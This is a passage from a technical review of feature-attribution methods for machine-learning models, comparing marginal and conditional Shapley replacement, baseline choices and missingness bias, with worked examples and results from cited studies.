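The explanations differed more for handwritten digits, where Covert and colleagues explained the network's error rather than its prediction. When missing pixels were filled with zero, black pixels always scored zero. The black gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, so filling with zero hid one of the most informative parts of the image. Most of the other combinations highlighted the gap.

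The same removal rule can work well with one summary and badly with another. Covert and colleagues used a surrogate model that handles missing pixels. Removing a single pixel had almost no effect, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, as in the example where either patch is enough. The resulting scores were mostly noise. Shapley values with the same surrogate gave a clear map, since they also remove pixels in large groups.

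The choice mattered less for the strongest signal in the third dataset. Covert and colleagues trained a simple model to classify breast cancers from the activity of 100 genes in 510 patients. Most combinations gave the highest score to ESR1, a gene that earlier research had linked to breast cancer.

### What a report of an attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should publish them with the heatmap or ranking. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use additive attributions, so that readers have what they need to recompute and interpret the scores. They group the assumptions into five choices, which the table shows for the examples above.

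| Choice | What it settles | In the worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the absence of a feature means | SHAP averages over data, LIME writes in grey |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Brightness 2 for SHAP, 3 for LIME, 0 for RISE and LRP |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | A straight line for integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | RISE keeps each patch half the time, LIME weights all masks equally |
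| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | LRP divides the output of 9 and leaves 2 on the bias |

Some choices apply only to certain methods. For example, SHAP has no conservation rule, and basic LRP has no perturbation distribution. Some choices also overlap, because the value function often determines the reference.

The worked examples show that such a report needs more than the method's name and its fill value or rule. For LIME with a fill value of zero, it also has to give the kernel width, which changes the scores in the second example from 0.5 to about 0.001. For LRP with the basic rule, it has to state whether the bias gets a share and how the software encodes brightness, because both change the scores in the linear example. For Grad-CAM, it has to name the layer.

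## Should a missing feature be inferred from the features that remain?

Suppose a model returns its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and the second feature is always a copy of the first, as when a table lists the same measurement twice. Each feature has a mean of 2, and both equal 4 in the input being explained. The model's output of 4 is therefore 2 above its mean output. SHAP divides this difference between the two features, and each feature's share depends on how SHAP draws missing values.

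| Features kept | Mean output, marginal replacement | Mean output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| First only | 4 | 4 |
| Second only | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The two rules give different results only when the second feature remains and the first is missing. Marginal replacement draws the first feature from the whole dataset, so the mean output is 2. Conditional replacement uses the copy to infer that the missing value is 4. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 0 under marginal replacement, which makes the second feature look irrelevant, and 1 and 1 under conditional replacement, which makes it look as important as the first.

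Researchers once treated the marginal rule as an easily computed approximation to the conditional rule, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts, but some now consider the marginal rule better.

### The case for conditional replacement

Marginal replacement runs the model on inputs where the two columns differ, although they are always equal in the data. This matters for models that use both columns but is harmless for a model that ignores the second. For any real input, all the models in the next table therefore give the same output as one another.

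| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $6x_1 - 5x_2$ | 12, −10 | 1, 1 |

No test on real data can distinguish these models, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of them. The scores of 12 and −10 describe what the last model would do if the columns differed. Conditional scores, by contrast, depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur. Frye et al. (2020) object to marginal replacement because it includes impossible combinations of values. Slack et al. (2020) also showed that people can build models to mislead explainers that query unrealistic inputs.

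*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other. It credits Aas et al. as the first to identify the problem and offer methods for computing conditional values properly.

Covert and colleagues treat the output for a partial input as an estimate of the label's probability given the kept features, so probability theory requires the estimates for different partial inputs to be consistent with each other. In the moving company example, 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. The model's mean output over all applicants is 0.5. This must equal 0.9 times the output when we know only that the applicant is a man, plus 0.1 times the output when we know only that the applicant is a woman. Under conditional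 replacement these outputs are 0.556 and 0, and the sum is 0.5. Under marginal replacement they are 0.5 and 0, and the sum is 0.45, so the estimates are inconsistent.

Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given data distribution, conditional replacement under that distribution is the only way of extending a model to partial inputs that satisfies the laws of probability. Marginal replacement satisfies them under the true distribution only if the features are independent. The path-dependent rule in TreeSHAP doesn't satisfy them under any distribution.

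The proof is sound, but it depends on interpreting a partial output as a probability (or, for regression, an expected value). Someone who wants to know what a program does when one of its input fields changes has no reason to accept that interpretation.

Covert and colleagues also draw on psychology to support conditional replacement. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to remove a surprising event from the story rather than add one, which Kahneman and Tversky called the downhill rule. Conditional replacement similarly gives more weight to plausible alternatives. This may make its explanations feel natural to people, but that is little evidence of how the model works.

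### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate a feature of a real object from the number that someone feeds into a model. A child's weight and height are related in the world, but typing 20 kilograms into the weight field doesn't change the number in the height field. They regard keeping some features and removing the rest as an intervention on the model's inputs, and write it with the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

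$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, and the right-hand side is marginal replacement. The equation holds regardless of the causal relationships in the real world, because it requires only that the model's inputs cause its output. The intervention makes the removed features independent of the kept ones but preserves the dependence among the removed features.

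On this view, SHAP should compute the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's equation 11, and the definition in their equation 9 is the mistake. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version, naming Aas et al. as an example.

Their main evidence is that conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses, as in the duplicate example. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had already pointed this out and proposed an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature must score zero if changing its value never changes the model's output. Shapley's own axioms allow credit for such a feature because they require a score of zero only if adding the feature never changes $u(S)$. Under conditional replacement, adding the second column to an empty set raises $u$ from 2 to 4.

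Sundararajan and Najmi also complain that under either rule, features the model treats identically can get different scores, as in the moving company example. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from the mean.

Janzing and colleagues then tested both rules on linear models. In each of 1,000 runs, they chose four columns at random from a dataset of smartphone movements and trained a model to predict one from the other three. They compared the scores with what they took to be each feature's true contribution, its weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal values were certain to come closer, because this product is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. They did, and they were especially precise in simulations where some features had a weight of zero. The experiment shows how far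 conditional values differ from marginal ones, which matters only if one already accepts the marginal definition.

### Does the answer depend on the question?

Kumar et al. (2020) object to both rules. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), they suggest that having two rules is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values as feature attributions. Each rule has a fault that the other avoids. Marginal replacement relies on inputs that may never occur, and conditional replacement makes the explanation depend on which columns the analyst lists. If the duplicate example had four identical columns instead of two, each would get a conditional score of 0.5, although the model would still read only the first.

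Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, recommend marginal replacement for describing a particular model and conditional replacement for learning about the data.

For a linear model, they show how correlation spreads credit. Suppose the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, each feature has a mean of 0 and a value of 1, and the last two features have a correlation of $\rho$. If the features are normally distributed with equal variances, the conditional scores are

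$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}$$

and the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlation. As the last two features become copies of each other, their conditional scores both approach 2.5.

The same effect appeared in a model of five-year mortality that Chen and colleagues trained on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit under conditional replacement, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a lender's model might rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that the lender deliberately left out. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

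To support using marginal replacement to describe models, researchers trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the mean, one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value.

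Chen and colleagues' case for conditional replacement concerns biology, where a researcher may care more about which genes matter than about a particular model. Lasso regression, which produces models with few features, may use only one of several correlated genes. Conditional values spread credit to the others, and in the experiment they recovered more of the truly relevant features than marginal values did. Marginal values also recovered more of these features with elastic net regression, which spreads weight among correlated features, than with lasso. So a researcher with this goal can change the model instead of the removal rule.

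The proposal resolves the duplicate example. If the user asks which column the program reads, the scores are 2 and 0, and if the user asks which columns carry information about the output, they are 1 and 1. It is less successful with the model $6x_1 - 5x_2$. The scores of 12 and −10 are true to its formula, but someone who asks how the model behaves on the inputs it will receive is also asking about the model, and for that person 1 and 1 is arguably the better answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* quotes Jethani et al. (2021) making a similar point, that conditional values reflect how the model depends on the information in a feature, as opposed to the feature's algebraic role. The marginal scores become useful if the columns might one day disagree, for instance after a sensor breaks, because they show that a small discrepancy could have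 a large effect.

Conditional values describe the data only through the model, so calling them "true to the data" is also too generous. If a model returns 2 for every input, every feature scores zero under either rule, however well it predicts the real outcome. Covert and colleagues show that, if the model is optimal, conditional replacement measures the information the features carry about the true label, but they acknowledge that models are rarely optimal.

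Neither rule shows a rejected applicant what to do. Paying off a loan also changes the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but the Lending Club test changes one column at a time. Conditional replacement captures the correlation between such columns but not which one affects the other. Advising the applicant requires knowledge of causes outside the model.

### Using only some of the dependence

Two recent approaches use part of what an analyst knows about how features are related. *RelShap* handles features with a known functional dependence, such as a postcode that determines a region. If the postcode remains, the method fills in the region from it. If only the region remains, the method draws a postcode without regard to it. Suppose a linear model gives the postcode feature a weight of 1 and the region feature a weight of 2, and their values lie 2.5 and 1.5 above their means. The marginal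 scores, which ignore the dependence, are 2.5 for the postcode and 3 for the region. Because the postcode determines the region, *RelShap* moves half of the region's score to the postcode, giving 4 and 1.5.

This prevents the postcode and region from contradicting each other whenever the postcode remains, but not when only the region remains. It can also credit a feature the model doesn't use. For example, if the model reads only the region, the postcode still gets half the credit.

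Asymmetric Shapley values instead use causal knowledge, averaging only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. In the duplicate example with conditional replacement, the cause scores 2 and the effect scores 0, even if the model reads only the effect. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies the idea to genetic data, notes that marginal values are the same with or without this restriction. That is true of additive models, where a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which features entered before it. If features interact, the order can matter under marginal replacement too.

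### Fixed fills and inpainting

RISE and fixed-colour LIME don't use the remaining pixels to infer the missing ones. With a fill value of 2, LIME and the corrected version of RISE therefore give the duplicate example scores of 2 and 0, as marginal replacement does. Covert and colleagues classify such fills as consistent with an imaginary distribution in which every feature always has its fill value.

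Inpainting applies the conditional rule to images. A generative model fills the hole with plausible content based on the remaining pixels. If the model has learned the distribution of images perfectly, running the classifier on one completed picture gives a rough estimate of the conditional average, and averaging over many completions makes the estimate more accurate. Prediction Difference Analysis, an earlier method, approximates this by using only the pixels that border the hole. The inpainting algorithms in the SHAP library also work from surrounding pixels, so they are more likely to extend the skin over a missing eye than to draw the eye.

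A face classifier that looks only at the left eye would illustrate the dispute about duplicates. If the left eye is hidden and the right eye remains, a good generative model can draw a matching left eye, and the classifier's output stays the same. SHAP and equally weighted LIME would then divide the credit between the eyes, although the classifier ignores the right one. Occlusion would give both eyes a score near zero, because the generative model restores whichever eye is hidden. With a grey fill, all three methods would credit only the left eye.

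Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added generative inpainting to LIME, occlusion and a third method. According to Covert and colleagues, this improved the methods' performance on many measures. Filling in missing regions realistically can therefore be worthwhile, but a region may then get credit for what it reveals about another region.

### Estimating conditional Shapley values

The conditional rule requires estimating what the removed features would be for every mask. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, divide the estimators into two families. Monte Carlo methods draw values for the removed features and average the model's outputs. Regression methods train a second model to predict the first model's output from the kept features alone, which works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional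 mean.

The Monte Carlo family includes several ways to draw values:

- Empirical methods take them from training rows that resemble the input in the kept features. In the version by Aas et al., a row at distance $D$ from the input gets a weight of $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the choice of $\sigma$ decides how similar a row must be to count.
- Parametric methods assume a known type of distribution. If the features are normally distributed, a formula gives the distribution of the removed ones directly from means and covariances.
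- Generative methods, such as variational autoencoders, learn the distribution without assuming its type. Frye et al. proposed a method of this kind.

Regression can use a separate model for each mask or a single surrogate for all masks. Separate models are usually more accurate, but 14 features require more than 16,000 of them. Olsen and Christensen avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on over 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the rows of a new table as context and makes predictions without further training.

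The researchers first simulated eight normally distributed features and compared each method's scores with the true conditional values. Parametric methods did best because the data had the distribution they assume, and they did notably worse on data from another distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, and it outperformed the generative methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9.

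For real data, nobody knows the true conditional values. Olsen and Christensen therefore used a measure from Frye et al., which is the mean squared difference between the model's output for the full input and the estimated output for a partial input, averaged over masks. The table compares marginal replacement with one version of TabPFN that treats each mask separately. The correlations cover only numerical features.

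| Dataset | Features | Mean absolute correlation | Error, marginal | Error, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.136 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.029 |

Marginal replacement approximates conditional replacement poorly on the abalone data, where most features measure a shellfish's size or weight and so rise and fall together. The difference is much smaller on the other datasets, though on the wine data separate random forests reached an error of 0.071, about half that of marginal replacement. The model being explained there was also a random forest, and Olsen and Christensen advise using a regression method that resembles the model. These errors don't show which rule is right, because conditional means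 minimise this measure by definition. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also used measures that favour one rule from the start.

Better estimators have made conditional values much more practical to compute. On the full abalone data, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the previous best method took roughly 12 hours, although only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. TabPFN still took about three days on the census data. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) aims to reduce computing time by approximation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features using copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution.

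TabPFN also accepts missing values, so removed columns can be marked as missing without replacing their values or making separate predictions for each mask. When Olsen and Christensen did this on the numerical abalone data, the error rose from 1.136 to 5.074 for the version in the table. They suspect this happened because the synthetic training tables rarely had a whole column missing. Adding rows with such gaps to the context reduced the error to 1.193.

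## Is any replacement neutral?

Marginal and conditional replacement both draw values from data. People who explain image classifiers more often replace every missing feature with one fill value, hoping that it is neutral and the model will behave as if the feature weren't there. The fill can change nothing if the feature already had that value, or change too much because the fill itself acts as evidence.

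### Features that already equal the fill value

A fixed baseline value can have a meaning nobody intended. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying. If the patient's blood sugar level is 0, which would be fatal, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the most alarming number in the record a score of 0, because it equals the baseline.

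Integrated gradients also misses parts of photographs that match the baseline colour. With a black baseline, it did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale that the classifier had correctly recognised. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

Other methods have the same limitation. If feature $i$ already equals its fill value, $u(S \cup \{i\}) = u(S)$ for every set $S$, so its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and occlusion score are all zero. This is why the black gap at the top of a handwritten 4 scored zero in Covert and colleagues' experiment.

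Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the inventors of integrated gradients knew about this zero score and considered it part of what a baseline is, since a missing feature ought to score zero. The score is correct as a measure of what makes this output differ from the output for a black image. It misleads readers who take it to mean that the black parts of the whale don't matter.

### Looking for a better value

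Sturmfels and colleagues compare four alternatives to a constant colour, each with its own weakness:

- The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel to black or white, whichever is farther away. No pixel can then equal its reference, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image. It also treats similar pixels very differently. If a linear model gives two pixels a weight of 1 and their brightnesses are 0.45 and 0.55, their references are 1 and 0, and they score −0.55 and 0.55.
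- A blurred copy of the image barely changes smooth areas, so fine detail tends to get the higher scores. LIME's default fill has a similar weakness with uniform superpixels.
- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value, which may happen to be close to the original.
- Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the original pixels, so each reference value is centred on the value it replaces.

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the effect of accidental matches, but with Gaussian noise it can also cancel out the scores. In a linear model, each score is the pixel's weight times the difference between its original and noisy values. That difference is positive as often as negative, so the scores average to zero, except for pixels near the limits of the brightness range.

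SHAP averages over real data instead of using a fixed baseline. A patient's blood sugar level of 0 then gets a large score, because other patients have higher levels. In a linear model, however, a feature now scores zero when its value equals the mean, no matter how large its weight. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether replacing a baseline with a distribution merely postpones the choice.

Another approach, proposed by Izzo et al. (2020), is to choose a baseline for its neutral output instead of its neutral appearance. A lender, for example, could use a baseline whose score lies exactly on the border between acceptance and refusal. The attributions then sum to the distance from that border, but many possible baselines can lie on it. In the earlier linear model, $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2$, suppose an output of 5 is neutral. The image with brightnesses 4 and 1 has an output of 9, so its attributions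 must sum to 4.

| Baseline with an output of 5 | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |

A neutral output determines the total attribution but not how it is divided between the patches, so the user needs another rule to choose among these baselines. The blind spot also returns in the last row, where the second patch gets no attribution because it equals its reference.

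In tabular data, even a feature's average value can be far from neutral. Replacing a patient's blood sugar with the average of a mostly healthy population gives a diabetes model a normal reading, which is evidence of health. Sridhar and colleagues cite Haug et al. (2021), a study of baselines for tabular data, as part of the evidence that importance scores can vary drastically with the replacement.

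### When the fill acts as evidence

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so every missing pixel must be given some value. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. The layers that follow accept any number of tokens, so a user can remove part of an image by dropping its tokens.

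In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues used this difference to study how blacked-out regions affect a classifier. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer of similar size (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and tested both on 10,000 photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, then blacked out squares for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

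In one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were blacked out. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" in two of these cases and "sea slug" in the other. Across the test set, with half the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's remained spread roughly evenly over the classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of ResNet-50's predictions bore little relation to its original prediction.

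The loss of important content can't explain most of this, because ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first. The results were much the same when they replaced black with ImageNet's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly recognise the subjects of fully blurred images.

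The shape of the removed region also affects the model's predictions. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when they removed random squares than when they removed the most salient ones first. The most salient squares tend to form one connected hole, while random squares leave small holes scattered across the image. They also showed that a mask's shape can reveal the class of the object it hides. For example, a hole cut along the outline of a dog leaves its silhouette, whatever colour fills it.

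In the comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S, both the network and the method of removing squares differ, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

### How to measure missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class with and without masking. Let $p_k$ be the share of ordinary inputs that it assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of masked inputs, where the masks remove each feature independently with some fixed probability. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

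$$B = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

$B$ is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. If a classifier labels 50% of ordinary scans "tumour" but 10% of masked scans, $B$ is 0.37. If it labels 26% of masked scans "tumour" instead, $B$ falls to 0.12.

They credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who instead plot the entropy of the predicted classes, $H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$. If the classifier spreads its predictions for ordinary inputs evenly over $K$ classes, then $B = \ln K - H$, so the divergence rises by as much as the entropy falls. ImageNet comes close to this case because its test images are balanced across classes.

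The measure misses errors that cancel out. If masking turned half of the "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and an equal number of "healthy" predictions into "tumour", $B$ would be zero even though many predictions had changed for no good reason.

$B$ can also count reasonable behaviour as bias. Suppose 10% of patients have a tumour and a mask hides the whole scan. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", so $B$ is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11. Perfect conditional replacement would give the same result, because it returns a tumour probability of 0.1 for everyone, which makes "healthy" the more likely class every time. A positive $B$ shows that masking shifts the predictions, but not how much of the shift the fill causes.

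### How the bias enters the scores

In a hypothetical scan of ten patches, one patch shows a tumour. Hiding that patch lowers the tumour probability by 0.4. Each black patch, wherever it is, lowers the probability by a further 0.05 because black shifts the classifier's output towards "healthy". With a black fill, occlusion, Shapley values and unpenalised LIME all give the tumour patch 0.45 and each of the other patches 0.05, so the nine irrelevant patches together receive half the credit. The scores satisfy completeness, so adding them up wouldn't reveal the problem.

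The ranking stays the same in this example because every black patch has the same effect. Scattered holes that resemble a crossword have less regular effects. LIME also replaces about half the superpixels in most of its altered images, which is well within the range where ResNet-50's predictions went wrong.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and 1,000 altered images per explanation, and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, lists from two different colours agreed little more than random lists would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the lists always agreed, but only because the colour never reaches the network, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanations are right.

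They then removed the squares that LIME ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, LIME's explanation of the network did about as well as an explanation of a different network or a random list. On ViT-S, LIME's explanation of ViT-S itself clearly did best. The test removes squares in the same way as LIME, so the ResNet-50 result may reflect a fault in the test as much as in the explanations. A method by Fong and Vedaldi (2017), which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, also did no better than random on ResNet-50.

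### Models that accept gaps

One remedy is to train the network on images with missing regions. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half the squares removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions much longer as squares were removed, and LIME's explanations of it became distinguishable from random ones. ViT-S behaved almost as before. However, the retrained ResNet-50 is a different model from the one to be explained, and Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that such training doesn't stop a network from relying on the shape of the mask.

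They propose a method called layer masking, which changes how an existing convolutional network processes a gap:

1. Blank the hidden region and fill a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible cells.
2. Apply the next convolution to the result. An output cell counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible cell.
3. Blank and pad the hidden region again before each later layer that slides a filter over the image.
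4. When the network averages each activation map at the end, average over the visible cells only.

Layer masking uses a strip between the image and the gap to prevent a sharp border. When Balasubramanian and Feizi filled the strip with zeros, the border produced high activations in the hidden layers, probably because it activated edge-detecting filters. With layer masking, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when up to half of each photograph's squares were removed. LIME's scores also matched the salient parts of the image better than with black or grey fills. But transformers were still more robust, and layer masking requires access to every layer of the network.

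Inpainting needs no such access, but like blurring, it is more realistic because it removes less information. A generative model can redraw the eye hidden in the earlier example, or the dog's snout that Balasubramanian and Feizi mention.

### Correcting the output of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model and the fill alone and correct the output. Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw class scores $z$ for a masked input and transforms them:

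$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction's only learned parameters are the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, which together contain six numbers when there are two classes. They are fitted to pairs of masked and unmasked inputs, so that the corrected scores for the masked input predict the class that the frozen model chose for the unmasked one. The fitting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Because the bias depends on how much is missing, the paper recommends a separate correction for each fraction of removed features.

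They tested MCal on a vision transformer for medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for medical exam questions, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, for medical tables. The table shows the average missingness bias $B$. "Other fill" means the mean colour for images and deleted words for text. "Built-in gaps" means the model ignores the missing parts, using its attention layers for images and text, and XGBoost's own handling of missing values for tables.

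| Dataset | No correction | Other fill | Retraining | Built-in gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
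| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

For images, neither black nor the mean colour was consistently more neutral. Filling with the mean colour reduced the bias on chest X-rays but more than doubled it on breast tissue. For tabular data, the paper describes both of the first two columns as filling in the mean, so the differences between them are hard to interpret.

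The results in the "built-in gaps" column suggest that a model can still be biased when it ignores missing patches. On brain scans, the transformer was slightly more biased when it ignored patches than when they were black. Some of this bias may be legitimate, since a classifier that can no longer see the tumour has good reason to return "healthy". XGBoost's bias more than doubled on two of the three tables. It uses gaps in the training data to learn where to send missing values, so its bias may have increased because those tables had few gaps.

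MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. MCal has some advantage on this measure, $B$, because at its best fit, the average corrected probability of each class over the fitting data equals that class's share of the predictions for unmasked inputs. This doesn't guarantee a low $B$, which counts only the most likely class, and a simpler correction that also has constant terms did far worse in the same comparison. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal also improved accuracy on masked inputs, which is better evidence than low bias because matching the class shares doesn't require classifying more inputs correctly.

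On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations scored better for the corrected model, because keeping only the top-ranked patches preserved more of the model's original confidence. But MCal is trained to preserve the original prediction on masked scans, so it could improve this result without improving the ranking.

They conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. If the class scores contained no information about the tumour, no transformation of them could recover it. A successful correction therefore means the evidence had reached the output and the fill had mainly shifted the scores. This argument is persuasive for these medical tasks, but they did not test it on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, $W$ would have a million entries, and the correction would have to undo a shift towards the crossword and maze classes. They acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds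 of model.

MCal also bears on the dispute over conditional replacement. It estimates how likely the original prediction was, given what remains of the input, but it uses only the model's output. If a face classifier uses only the left eye and that eye is blacked out, the output is the same whatever the right eye looks like. MCal therefore can't use the right eye to infer the left one, although inpainting could, and the right eye still scores zero. However, the corrected model is a new function, and a single correction for all masks may also change its output for the complete input, in which case its attributions would explain a prediction that the original model never made.

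Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that the alterations used for explanations systematically make models poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is correct on, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. They prove that poor calibration harms the explanations and propose a recalibration method called ReCalX. A model can be poorly calibrated without favouring any class, for example if it is too confident in every prediction.

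### Removing words from a language model's input

The two text datasets in the table show that deleting words isn't neutral for a language model, even though words seem easier to remove than pixels because what remains is still a sequence of words. Sridhar and colleagues first replaced words with the placeholder "UNKWORDS". When they deleted the words instead, the bias fell slightly on MedQA, from 0.161 to 0.150, but rose on MedMCQA, from 0.189 to 0.259.

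Deletion moves the remaining words closer together, and the model's representation of a word often depends on its position. An attention mask avoids this by keeping every word in place but preventing the model from using the removed ones. It reduced the bias to 0.027 on MedQA but only to 0.140 on MedMCQA. Even with a mask, a question that has lost half its words is unlike ordinary text. Retraining on incomplete inputs worked well for images and tables but barely helped for these questions.

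### When absence is the evidence

In some data, the model needs to detect the absence of a signal. High-resolution manometry records the pressure in a patient's oesophagus during a swallow, and weak or absent pressure indicates several disorders, so an all-zero baseline resembles a severe case of disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that the baseline for a medical recording should be a normal version of the same recording.

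They generate it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from that code. They adjust the code for the patient's image until the classifier labels the reconstruction "normal" with enough confidence, then use that reconstruction as the baseline for integrated gradients. In a variant, they average over 50 slightly different normal versions.

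The next table shows how well each baseline's attributions matched regions marked as diseased. The measure is the chance that a pixel inside the region scores higher than one outside, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
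| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One generated normal case | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 generated normal cases | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The generated baselines helped most on manometry, where the problem is worst, although 73% of the attribution there still fell outside the marked region. On chest X-rays, which showed collapsed lungs as dark areas, a plain white baseline did slightly better than the generated ones. Geiger and colleagues report that their autoencoder often failed to produce realistic X-rays. Its errors can also add false attributions, because any detail it fails to reproduce becomes a difference between the input and the baseline.

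Agreement with marked regions doesn't prove that the attributions describe the classifier, which may rely on something outside those regions. The generated baseline isn't neutral either, because it is strong evidence of health and the classifier is confident about it. Geiger and colleagues' baseline in effect represents the absence of disease rather than the absence of information. That suits a doctor who asks why a recording looks abnormal, much as Merrick and Taly compared a refused borrower with accepted ones, but someone must decide what normal means.

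### Do LRP and Grad-CAM escape?

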